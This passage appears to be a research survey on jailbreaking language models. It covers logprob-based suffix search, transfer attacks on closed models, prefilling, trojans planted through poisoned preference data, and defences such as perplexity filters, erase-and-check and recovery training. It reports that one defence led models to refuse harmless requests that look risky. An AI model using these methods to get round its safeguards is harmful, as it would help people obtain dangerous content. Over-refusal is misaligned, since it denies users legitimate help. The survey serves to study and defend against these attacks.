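Scoring a whole target sentence this way took two queries per token, so a budget of 25,000 queries would have allowed only 21 rounds of search. Sitawarin and colleagues saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model failed to produce the next target word, and by using an open-weight model to shortlist candidates. Their attack succeeded on 84% of requests to one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% on Llama-2-7B, which they treated as if it were behind the same API. Hayase and colleagues combined the bias with a helper model in a similar way, and made GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduce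 79.6% of their harmful strings for no more than ten cents each. About 28% of the strings needed no search, because the model continued a repetition in the prompt.

In March 2024 OpenAI changed the parameter so that it no longer affected the logprobs the API returned. The formula needs those biased values, so the method stopped working. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe both attacks as ineffective since then, but Hayase and colleagues note that in May 2024 an attacker could still work out a logprob, with many more queries, by adjusting the bias until the target word became the model's output. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Their best method without logprobs took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when they could combine the bias with the top five logprobs.

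OpenAI probably made the change to stop people from copying its models, not to prevent jailbreaks. Carlini and colleagues had used the same two features to copy the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, and both OpenAI and Google modified their APIs in response. The change disabled two jailbreak attacks as a side effect, but OpenAI kept the list of top logprobs, which was all that the search by Andriushchenko and colleagues needed.

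### RAILS: random search without a template

That search relied on a long hand-written template, so its results don't show what scores can achieve alone. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) tested RAILS (random iterative local search), which uses neither a template nor gradients. It starts with a random suffix, tries 1,024 random changes in each round and continues from the best one.

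Like GCG, RAILS searches for a suffix that makes an entire affirmative opening likely, but it adds a stricter objective. The usual loss averages the target tokens' negative logprobs, scoring each token as if the model had already written the ones before it. This can favour the wrong suffix, as in this invented example with the target "The culprit is".

| Suffix | "The" | "culprit" | "is" | Whole opening | Most likely reply |
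|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 | a refusal |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.18 | the spoiler |

The usual loss is lower for suffix A, because A makes the opening as a whole more likely. But with A, the first word of a refusal is more likely than "The", so a model that always picks its top token starts a refusal instead of writing "The culprit". The stricter loss compares the target with what the model would write, and after the first mismatch it gives every later token a fixed penalty of 100 instead of its own score. "Culprit" and "is" receive this penalty under A but not under B, so the search selects B. The final objective weights the stricter loss at 90% and the usual loss at 10%.

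Nurlanov and colleagues compared a basic version of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B. Each method had 250,000 evaluations, a 20-token suffix and one final attempt per request. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points). The difference is within the margin of error, so gradients gave no measurable advantage in this test.

Sitawarin and colleagues found a larger effect in a similar test. Their improved version of GCG made Llama-2-7B produce the exact target opening for 94% of requests, and for 78% when they removed the gradients and picked candidates at random. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%. Gradients can help, but an attacker who has only scores can achieve most of the same success rate.

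These scores were more complete than a commercial service would usually provide. RAILS ran on open-weight models and could read the logprob of any target token, however unlikely. If a service listed only the 20 most likely tokens, the target token might not be among them when the search started from a random suffix, and the search would then have no score to improve.

### A likely opening is not yet an answer

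The full version of RAILS reached 80% on Llama-2-7B, nearly twice the rate of the basic version. Most of the gain came from dealing with a flaw in the objective. The search rewards an affirmative opening, but the judge checks for a harmful answer, and a prompt can produce either without the other. For example, Nurlanov and colleagues report a Llama-2 reply that begins "Sure, I can't satisfy your request".

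Attacks also often succeed without the reply repeating the target opening. On the newer of the two GPT-3.5 versions that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked, people judged 37 of 50 attacks successful, but only 6 of those 37 replies repeated the target opening. Some of the others worded it differently, and some went straight to the content. A search that relies only on the target opening can therefore discard prompts that would have worked.

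To reduce this problem, RAILS keeps a record of every candidate it scores. When the search ends, it selects the 50 candidates with the lowest loss and the best candidate from each of 50 randomly chosen rounds. The model writes full replies to all 100, and a judge removes the prompts that failed. The final test uses up to 20 of those that remain. The success rate was still 78% with only one final attempt and 77% without the stricter loss, so most of the success came from choosing from the search history.

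Variety among the candidates also helped. Those with the lowest loss tend to be near-copies of one another, so if one fails, the others probably will too. Selecting only by loss succeeded about 78% of the time in validation, compared with 86% for the mixed selection.

GCG was run without this selection step. It also evaluates many candidates, and a judge might find better ones among them than the one with the lowest loss. The gap between 80% and 45% is therefore little evidence of a difference between the two search algorithms, which did about equally well at equal compute. It shows instead that an attacker should use scores to produce a shortlist and then read the replies before choosing a prompt.

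### Attacks on services that return no scores

If a service hides its scores, an attacker can use another model's scores instead. RAILS can optimise one suffix against several open-weight models at once, even if they divide text into different tokens, which is difficult with gradients. Nurlanov and colleagues tried the resulting prompts on three closed models, with up to 20 prompts per request.

| Models used for the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
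|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The highest rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5, but no single set of source models produced all three. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that searching across models with different tokenizers is the key to transfer. The evidence for this is weak on GPT-4 Turbo, where the rate rose from 12.2% to 22.0%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests, so that rise would be from five requests to nine. The two OpenAI models date from November 2023 and the Gemini model from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

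In a transfer attack, the attacker gets no feedback from the target model during the search, and so cannot improve a suffix that fails. The suffix from GPT-4 failed on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

An attacker without log-probabilities can get feedback from the model's text replies, as PAIR does. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had the target model compare candidate prompts. Asking it to rate a single input from 1 to 100 didn't work, because the answers clustered on a few values such as 5 and 95. Asking it to choose between two inputs worked much better. In a check on an open-weight model that reads images, the model's choices agreed well with its hidden scores, and when it wrongly chose the new input, the two scores were nearly equal. Its more common error was rejecting a real improvement, which only slowed the search.

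Zhang and colleagues ran a random search using these comparisons instead of logprobs. They tested the 50 AdvBench requests that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used, started from that team's model-specific prompts, and allowed up to 200 queries per request.

| Model | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with text comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
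| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

The two kinds of feedback did equally well on the first three models, although no difference could appear at a success rate of 100%. On GPT-4.1 mini, the comparisons did much better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an affirmative word may have triggered the model's defences. If so, this is another case where a precise score was less useful than a rough judgement because the score measured the wrong goal.

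GPT-4o mini gave the method no feedback because it refused to make the comparisons during jailbreak attempts, and one small model always chose the first option, whatever the order. Developers could train other models to refuse such comparisons too. The search also started from prompts that people had already adapted to each model, so the results don't show that text feedback can replace that work.

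*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded with even less information, using only a safeguard's yes-or-no verdicts.

### What hiding logprobs achieves

Hiding log-probabilities removes the most precise feedback available to a black-box attacker, and the easiest to get. The attacker can no longer use random search to directly raise the probability of a chosen first word, and must rely on transferring attacks from other models, which is unreliable, or on text feedback, which some models don't provide. This can make an attack slower and more expensive, and may stop attackers who have only one method.

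The protection that hiding logprobs gives a particular model is harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues could compare text feedback with logprobs on four models. Text feedback worked at least as well on all four, so hiding logprobs would not have prevented the attack. The attack succeeded less often on Claude Sonnet 4, at 40%, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the search with logprobs for comparison. The model's resistance may come from the missing logprobs, better training or both.

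Hiding logprobs also hurts legitimate users. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking a model for changes every hour costs $0.14 a year with logprobs and at least $146 with text-based methods. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that removing both logprobs and logit bias would make an API much less useful without stopping attacks such as PAIR. A provider could add noise to the scores instead, but Carlini and colleagues warn that enough noise to block their own attack could make a model less useful. They also doubt that a provider could hide the information completely in the long run, because users want it and other settings can leak it.

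Hiding log-probabilities can also make a model look more robust than it is, much as useless gradients did for the image classifiers that Athalye and colleagues re-examined. A developer can use the log-probabilities to run the same search internally and check whether the model resists the attack or outsiders just lack the information to find one that works.

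## Experiments on limits to the adversarial suffix

An attacker who can read log-probabilities still has to decide how long the suffix should be, which tokens it may contain and whether it must read like ordinary language. Attackers often set such limits to make the search easier, and these are worth setting if they improve the search's results. Developers also set limits, for example with a filter that rejects gibberish. A limit used as a defence has to stop even attackers who know about it and search within it.

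The limits matter because the search space is enormous. The Llama-2 models that Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a 2024 contest have a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, so the number of possible 25-token suffixes is

32,001²⁵ ≈ 4.3 × 10¹¹²

A search of 10,000 iterations tries almost none of the possible suffixes. It can still succeed because more than one suffix can work and the attacker can use the logprob to tell which changes help. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by 32,001, which gives the attacker more options but also more to search.

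### How long the suffix should be

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a 25-token suffix after comparing several lengths on Gemma-7B, using 1,000 iterations instead of the usual 10,000. Beyond 25 tokens, the target word's logprob was worse on average, even though a longer suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust and should in principle do at least as well. They attributed this to a harder optimisation problem. Very long suffixes also distracted the model. With 60 tokens, it often began with the target word but then answered an unrelated request. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate of any length tested, but not the lowest logprob, so poor optimisation can't fully explain the low success rate.

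Using RAILS, their random search without a template, Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, the model they searched on, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They suggest that long suffixes overfit to quirks of the source model that other models don't share.

*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) found that success kept rising with suffix length. The attack needs the model's weights. It uses gradients to adjust a block of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model, whether or not they match any real tokens. The same model then puts the result into words, and the attack tries this text as a suffix. If it fails, the next round starts from that text. The finished suffixes read like passages from everyday messages. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 13% with 50 tokens, 19.5% with 100, 42% with 200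 and 65% with 300, the longest length tested. Text that the model produced from random numbers succeeded on only 2% of requests, so the suffixes did more than confuse the model.

| Attack | Best length | Search effort | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random search, on Gemma-7B | 25 | 1,000 candidates | GPT-4, top rating only |
| RAILS, on Llama-2 | 40 to 60 | hundreds of thousands of candidates | a trained classifier |
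| RAILS, transferred to closed models | 5 to 20 | no search on the target | a trained classifier |
| LARGO, on Llama-2-7B | 300 | up to 15 rounds of gradient optimisation | a keyword rule |

These results can all be true because the experiments differ in more than suffix length, including in the size of the search. If each iteration changes four adjacent tokens, 1,000 iterations change each position about 160 times in a 25-token suffix but only about 67 times in a 60-token suffix. RAILS evaluates far more candidates, so it can make use of the extra positions, and LARGO adjusts all positions at once. The best length on Gemma-7B is therefore the best for a short random search, and it might be longer with the full 10,000 iterations.

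The judging criteria also differed in how they handled off-topic replies. Requiring GPT-4's top rating ruled out such replies, and the selection step in RAILS removes many of the prompts that cause them. Li and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained keywords from the request and no refusal phrase. In one of their listed successes, the suffix is about a delayed delivery and the reply advises a would-be bank robber to be patient. When they rescored the 200-token results with a stricter judge, the ASR fell from 42% to 28%. They did not report scores from the stricter judge for other lengths, so some of the rise to 65% may come from replies that mention the request without answering it.

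*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) ran ordinary GCG on three models with 50 requests each and found that lengthening the suffix from 20 to 30 tokens raised the average ASR from 77% to 81%.

### What the tokens in a suffix do

Mu and colleagues tested whether every token in the suffix was necessary. They gave each token an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and added a penalty that pushed the weights down during the search. Tokens that contributed little ended up with low weights. The program deleted these tokens, then restored any whose removal made the attack worse.

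On average, the program could delete only 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token one (a little over two). The ASR hardly changed, at 77% and 78%. In the most extreme example, the program cut a 30-token suffix to 18. Mu and colleagues present this as evidence of redundancy, but the averages suggest that most of the tokens in a suffix found by GCG are necessary. A defence that deletes a few tokens at random would therefore have a good chance of damaging the suffix if the attacker hadn't prepared for it.

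*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines how the suffix tokens act inside the model. Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw information from earlier ones. Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's answer to mark where the answer begins, and the suffix comes right before them.

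The researchers made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each optimised on a single request. When they blocked the formatting tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed, even when the researchers forced the answer to begin with an affirmative word. Blocking other tokens from attending to the suffix had much less effect. In a second experiment, they copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. This made most of the failed attacks succeed, although their prompts had not changed.

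To measure a suffix's influence, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last formatting token into contributions from each part of the prompt. If **a** is the suffix's contribution and **y** the total, the suffix's dominance is

(**a** · **y**) / (**y** · **y**)

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored at least 1.5 times as high as other added text, including hand-written jailbreak instructions. In successful attacks, the contribution of the harmful request nearly disappeared in the upper layers.

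Suffixes that worked on more requests also had higher dominance. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This correlation could have another cause, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also changed dominance directly. Rewarding it during the search made suffixes up to five times as general, and suppressing it inside the model at least halved the attacks' success with little loss of the model's usefulness.

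This may also explain why 60-token suffixes led Gemma-7B off topic. A suffix has to weaken the request's influence enough to prevent a refusal, but if it weakens that influence too much, the model may answer something else. This is a conjecture, because the attention experiments did not compare suffix lengths.

### Restricting the permitted tokens

For the 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, the organisers, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, supplied five versions of Llama-2-7B. Each had a different trojan, a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They had planted the trojans by tampering with a small share of the human preference data used in training. Contestants had to find the strings using a set of harmful requests and a reward model, which scores replies for safety. A random search over the whole vocabulary would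 have been far too slow.

Even a five-token string has about 3.4 × 10²² possibilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who won the contest, reasoned that the trojan's tokens must have appeared unusually often in the tampered data, so training should have moved their embeddings unusually far. All five models came from the same base model, so they started with identical embeddings. For each pair of models, the team ranked tokens by the distance between their embeddings in the two models and kept the top 1,000. A token became a candidate for a model only if it appeared in all four of that model's lists.

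This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. For the fifth, the team used longer lists and kept 480. With 62 candidates there are about 916 million five-token strings, few enough for random search to make progress.

The team reports the reward model's average scores on new requests, summed over the five models. Lower scores mean less safe replies. The total was 12.66 with no added string, −30.22 with the team's strings and −37.48 with the real trojans. The runner-up's strings totaled −29.21. On the four models with small candidate pools, the team's strings scored within one point of the real trojans. On the model with 480 candidates, they scored −6.30, compared with −11.96 for the real trojan. The larger pool may explain this wider gap, but one model is too few to show that it does.

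An attacker can't repeat this against a commercial service, because it requires the weights of several closely related models. More generally, prior knowledge about which tokens matter can help more than a better search algorithm.

Attackers on commercial services face a different restriction on tokens. Their search chooses tokens, but the service accepts text and may split it into different ones. The contest team discarded any string that changed when they converted it to text and back. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of this mismatch on Llama-3-8B behind a filter for unnatural text. Their attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests when the tokens matched exactly, and on 9.3% when they skipped this check. A test that skips the check could therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

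### Fluency and perplexity filters

Optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, which suggests a simple defence: reject any prompt that is too unlike natural text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

Suppose a customer's message to the bookshop has four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 (invented numbers). Its perplexity is about 4, as if four tokens were equally likely at each step. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity would be 10,000. Li and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 65 for LARGO's suffixes and 3,250 for GCG's in attacks on Llama-2-7B.

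A fluent suffix also has to be longer to allow as many possibilities. If each position has about 65 plausible choices instead of 32,001, matching 25 unrestricted tokens takes about 62 tokens. This estimate is crude, but it helps explain why LARGO did poorly with 50 tokens.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested what a fluency limit achieves once attackers adapt to it. Their filter uses a table of word-pair counts instead of a neural network. They counted how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of public text, and estimated the probability of token w after token v as

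p(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

with one added to each count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. The filter computes the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in a prompt and rejects the prompt if any run exceeds 38,276. This threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

The filter is lenient because an attacker can use a very rare pair as long as its neighbours are common. A run of eight tokens contains seven pairs. Suppose six have a probability of 1 in 100 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion (these numbers are also invented). The perplexity is the seventh root of 100⁶ × 10⁹, which is 1,000, so the prompt passes easily.

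The experiment covered 300 requests from HarmBench, ten open-weight models and five attacks. The filter cut the success of the unadapted versions of GCG and the template with random search to practically zero. The researchers then changed each attack to consider only candidates that pass the filter. For random search, they drew replacements from the 100,000 most common token pairs and kept a change only if it improved the score and passed the filter. Their first adaptations of this attack were weaker, and they developed the final version after talking with the attack's designers.

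The table gives success rates averaged over the ten models. AutoDAN evolves hand-written prompts, and BEAST builds a suffix token by token while keeping several partial versions.

| Attack | Original attack, no filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The strongest attack's success rate fell by only 7 points on average, and it still did far better than the attacks designed to produce fluent text. Its success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. Boreiko and colleagues found that the original attack on Llama-3.1-8B already used fairly common token pairs, so the filter excluded fewer of the pairs it used.

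Chen and colleagues saw an even larger change with a filter based on a language model's perplexity. They used an improved version of GCG with 20-token suffixes and 50 requests. When they optimised the suffixes on the bare models and then switched the filter on, the three models refused 70% to 100% of the requests. None of the models refused any requests when the suffixes were optimised with the filter on. This second search used no gradients, and adding them made it worse, but it needed scores from the complete system. It would be harder for an outsider who gets the same refusal message from the filter and the model.

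The same experiments also show the effect of self-transfer, which reuses the previous suffix instead of starting afresh on each request. With 100 search steps, the attack on Llama-3-8B behind the filter succeeded on 88.0% of requests with self-transfer and 36.0% without it. Running the attack for up to 500 steps raised the success rate with self-transfer to 99.3%.

A developer could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold until only 95% of ordinary text passed, the adapted random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even the lenient version rejected many requests in other languages. It blocked 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but 29.0% of their German translations, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. The researchers consider this fairly good for a filter built on English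 text, but few services could reject more than a quarter of their German users' messages. Counts from a more balanced collection of text would probably help.

A filter based on the target model's own perplexity protected Llama-2-7B no better than one based on pair counts. On 50 requests, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, compared with 90% with no filter. The perplexity filter did make the median attack take nearly seven times as much computation as with no filter, while the pair-count filter made it take 1.5 times as much. Boreiko and colleagues warn that a defence like this can look strong merely because researchers run out of computing time, a limit that an attacker with a larger budget would not face.

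### Guarantees up to a maximum length

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved that no suffix of up to d tokens, a limit chosen in advance, can get past their defence. Testing could only have shown that the attacks they tried failed. The defence, called erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. If it labels any of these versions harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

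The proof assumes that the filter classifies the plain request P as harmful and that the attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens. Deleting the suffix leaves exactly P, so P is one of the shortened versions the filter checks, and the defence rejects the prompt whatever the suffix contains.

The defence therefore catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches plain ones. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a small classifier that the researchers trained for the task, caught all 120 test requests. Its training requests came from the same collection, so this result may not carry over to different kinds of harmful request. With d set to 20, the defence accepted 97% of harmless prompts when it used Llama 2 and 98% when it used DistilBERT.

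The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the request intact and adds at most d tokens, all at the end. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to tokens inserted anywhere, but the number of versions to check grows very quickly. For a 20-token request with six tokens scattered through it, there are 313,912 ways to delete up to six tokens. With the fast classifier, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two added tokens to 28.11 seconds for six. Attacks often add many more than six tokens, and the template that Andriushchenko and colleagues put around each request is far longer.

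Added text can also change what a request means. A customer might ask the bookshop's assistant, "Who is the culprit? Don't tell me, just say whether I've met them yet." Once erase-and-check deletes the second sentence, only a request for a spoiler remains, so it rejects the message. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to guarantees that cover very long suffixes.

Their own guarantee is for defences that randomly alter the prompt. The defence makes many copies of the prompt, replaces some tokens at random in each, and runs a detector on them all. With a quarter of the tokens replaced and Llama-3-8B as the detector, they could guarantee detection against an average of 6.41 substituted tokens. This figure counts only substitutions within a padded region of fixed length, so it doesn't cover every six-token suffix, or any insertions or deletions. The guarantee also requires a very sensitive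 detector that flags a prompt if more than about 5 in 100,000 altered copies look harmful. In a related test without a suffix, raising that threshold to 1 in 10 reduced the guarantee to zero.

The random defences did much better in ordinary attack tests, where the models still refused 62% to 88% of requests. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on these figures, because randomness may simply make the attacker's search fail, as it did in early tests of image classifiers. The true robustness lies between the small guaranteed level and the high test result.

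### Training on short suffixes

Developers can also train a model on adversarial suffixes, as Mazeika and colleagues did with R2D2. Long suffixes make such training slow, so it would help if short ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that they are. In their analysis, the limit on the model's error under attack grows with the ratio

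√M_test / M_train

where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train the length used in training. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep the ratio the same. The result describes how the lengths should scale. It doesn't mean that training on 10 tokens is enough to stop a 100-token suffix.

The proof applies to a one-layer transformer without the usual non-linear steps, which is much simpler than a chatbot and learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. The "suffix" is a set of extra examples that the attacker can shift by a limited distance. The proof also assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the original prompt, and it uses a simplified training objective. It gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error could follow a different pattern. Experiments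 are needed to test whether any of this holds for real language models.

Fu and colleagues trained five open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For GCG, the correlation between the ASR and the predicted ratio was above 0.7 on every model. Training on 20 tokens reduced the ASR by at least 30% in all their experiments and took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with around 20 hours for 50 tokens. The correlation was less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, it was almost zero or slightly negative for three of the four other suffix attacks, and not statistically significant for the fourth. This was sometimes because training had already reduced an attack's success to nearly zero.

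### Attacks that need no suffix

Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks without a suffix. DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, stopped working altogether on both models they tested once training used 20-token suffixes. PAIR, which rewrites the request, remained more effective.

| Model | No adversarial training | Trained on 20 tokens | Trained on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
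| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 25% | 26% |

Training on suffixes gave some protection against PAIR, but training on longer suffixes gave no more. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate was higher after training on 50-token suffixes than on 20-token ones. R2D2 showed a similar gap in success rate between GCG and the template that includes an example answer.

Fluency filters do not block rewritten requests because they are already fluent. In Boreiko and colleagues' tests, PAIR had an average success rate of 13% both with and without the filter. The adapted random search was much stronger, so an attacker facing that filter would have done better to keep the suffix and make it more natural. The guarantee from erase-and-check is easier to avoid, because it does not apply to a reworded request.

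Limits on the suffix therefore stop attackers who reuse an old suffix or run unmodified GCG, and they make the search harder for others. The filters and training methods tested so far have not stopped attackers who adapt to them, and the formal guarantees cover only a small part of what an attacker can do. Boreiko and colleagues also excluded prefilling from their tests. Where a service allows prefilling, a filter on the user's message does not check the prefilled text.

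## Experiments on prefilling the model's answer

Prefilling lets an attacker write the start of the model's answer instead of searching for a prompt that makes the model write it. Random search may take thousands of queries to make one affirmative word likely.

Prefilling has ordinary uses. A programmer who needs a reply in a strict data format can start the reply with the opening bracket, and the model will usually continue in that format. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, point out that this constrains the output more reliably than an instruction in the prompt, and some companies built the feature into their APIs. Prefilling is always available with an open-weight model because the user's own software assembles the text that the model continues.

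### How a fixed opening gets past a refusal

In an ordinary reply, the model draws its first token from p(· | x), where x is the prompt and the dot stands for any token in the vocabulary. In a prefilled reply, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model's own writing begins with

yₖ₊₁ ~ p(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The sign ~ means the software draws the token on the left from the distribution on the right. The weights and the request are the same as before, but the model now continues from an opening that it would rarely have written on its own.

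Suppose the murderer in the bookshop's novel is called Hartley. The table gives the probability of each word of the spoiler, given the words above it (all numbers are invented).

| Next word | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| "culprit" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "is" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Hartley" | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Whole sentence | 0.41 | 0.013 |

Refusal training has made the sentence about 32 times less likely, nearly all of it by making the first word less likely. A customer who prefills "The culprit is" skips the first three rows and gets the name with a probability of 0.75, only slightly below the 0.80 before training. The model can still refuse, but only partway through a sentence that has begun to answer, as in "The culprit is a secret I have to keep", and few of its training examples will have looked like that.

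### The shallow alignment account

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that real models resemble this example. They call alignment shallow if it changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. In their view, this one weakness helps explain why prefilling, adversarial suffixes and several other attacks work.

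Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then prefilled similar openings in the answers of the base model, which has had no refusal training. Without a prefilled opening, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can therefore look aligned just by reliably starting its answers with the words of a refusal.

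To find out whether refusal training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models along the text of harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ p_aligned(w) × log( p_aligned(w) / p_base(w) )

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the harmful answer so far. If we count only whether the next word matches the spoiler, D in the bookshop table is about 0.81 at "The" and 0.007 at "Hartley". The researchers also found that divergence in the Llama and Gemma models was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

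Prefilling tests the account more directly. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful answers when asked normally, but it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given 40 tokens. The 57.0% rate is not far below the base model's 68.6%, so a short prefill undid most of what the training had achieved. The remaining gap could reflect some effect of the training beyond the answer's opening, though not a large one.

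Qi and colleagues think the training process makes this outcome likely. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In the later stage of training, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it has written itself, so once it opens every risky answer with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Another of their experiments supports the account. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR to 88.9%. When the researchers strongly penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, and only weakly penalised changes to those of later tokens, the same fine-tuning raised it to just 4.6%.

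### Training the model to recover

If prefilling works because models are never trained to refuse partway through an answer, the natural remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. For a bookshop assistant that must not reveal endings, such an answer might read, "The culprit is I'm sorry, I can't give away the ending." They omitted the harmful start half the time and otherwise made it 1 to 100 tokens long. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its normal behaviour on other requests.

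| Harmful tokens prefilled | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also reduced GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests from 65.6% to 19.0%. In a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. These are good results for 256 examples, but the test prefills had the same form as the training ones, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of prefill.

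*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared recovery training with other defences on five models and found a larger drawback. The tests included 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of these before the training and 26% after it, although it still answered nearly all ordinary instructions. Gemma-2-2B fell from 98% to 40%. Gemma-2-9B kept answering all of them, but the training gave it little protection, and the average ASR of six prompt-based attacks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. On some models, then, the training worked partly by making the model refuse harmless requests that looked risky.

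Later training methods also target tokens deeper in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Models trained this way also resisted prefilling better, as expected under the shallow alignment account.

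### Prefilling on commercial services

The best-known results on a commercial service come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who in 2024 combined their hand-written template with a prefilled opening that matched the request. They report 100% success on the 50 AdvBench requests with Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are now historical because Anthropic has removed prefilling from the API of its newer models.

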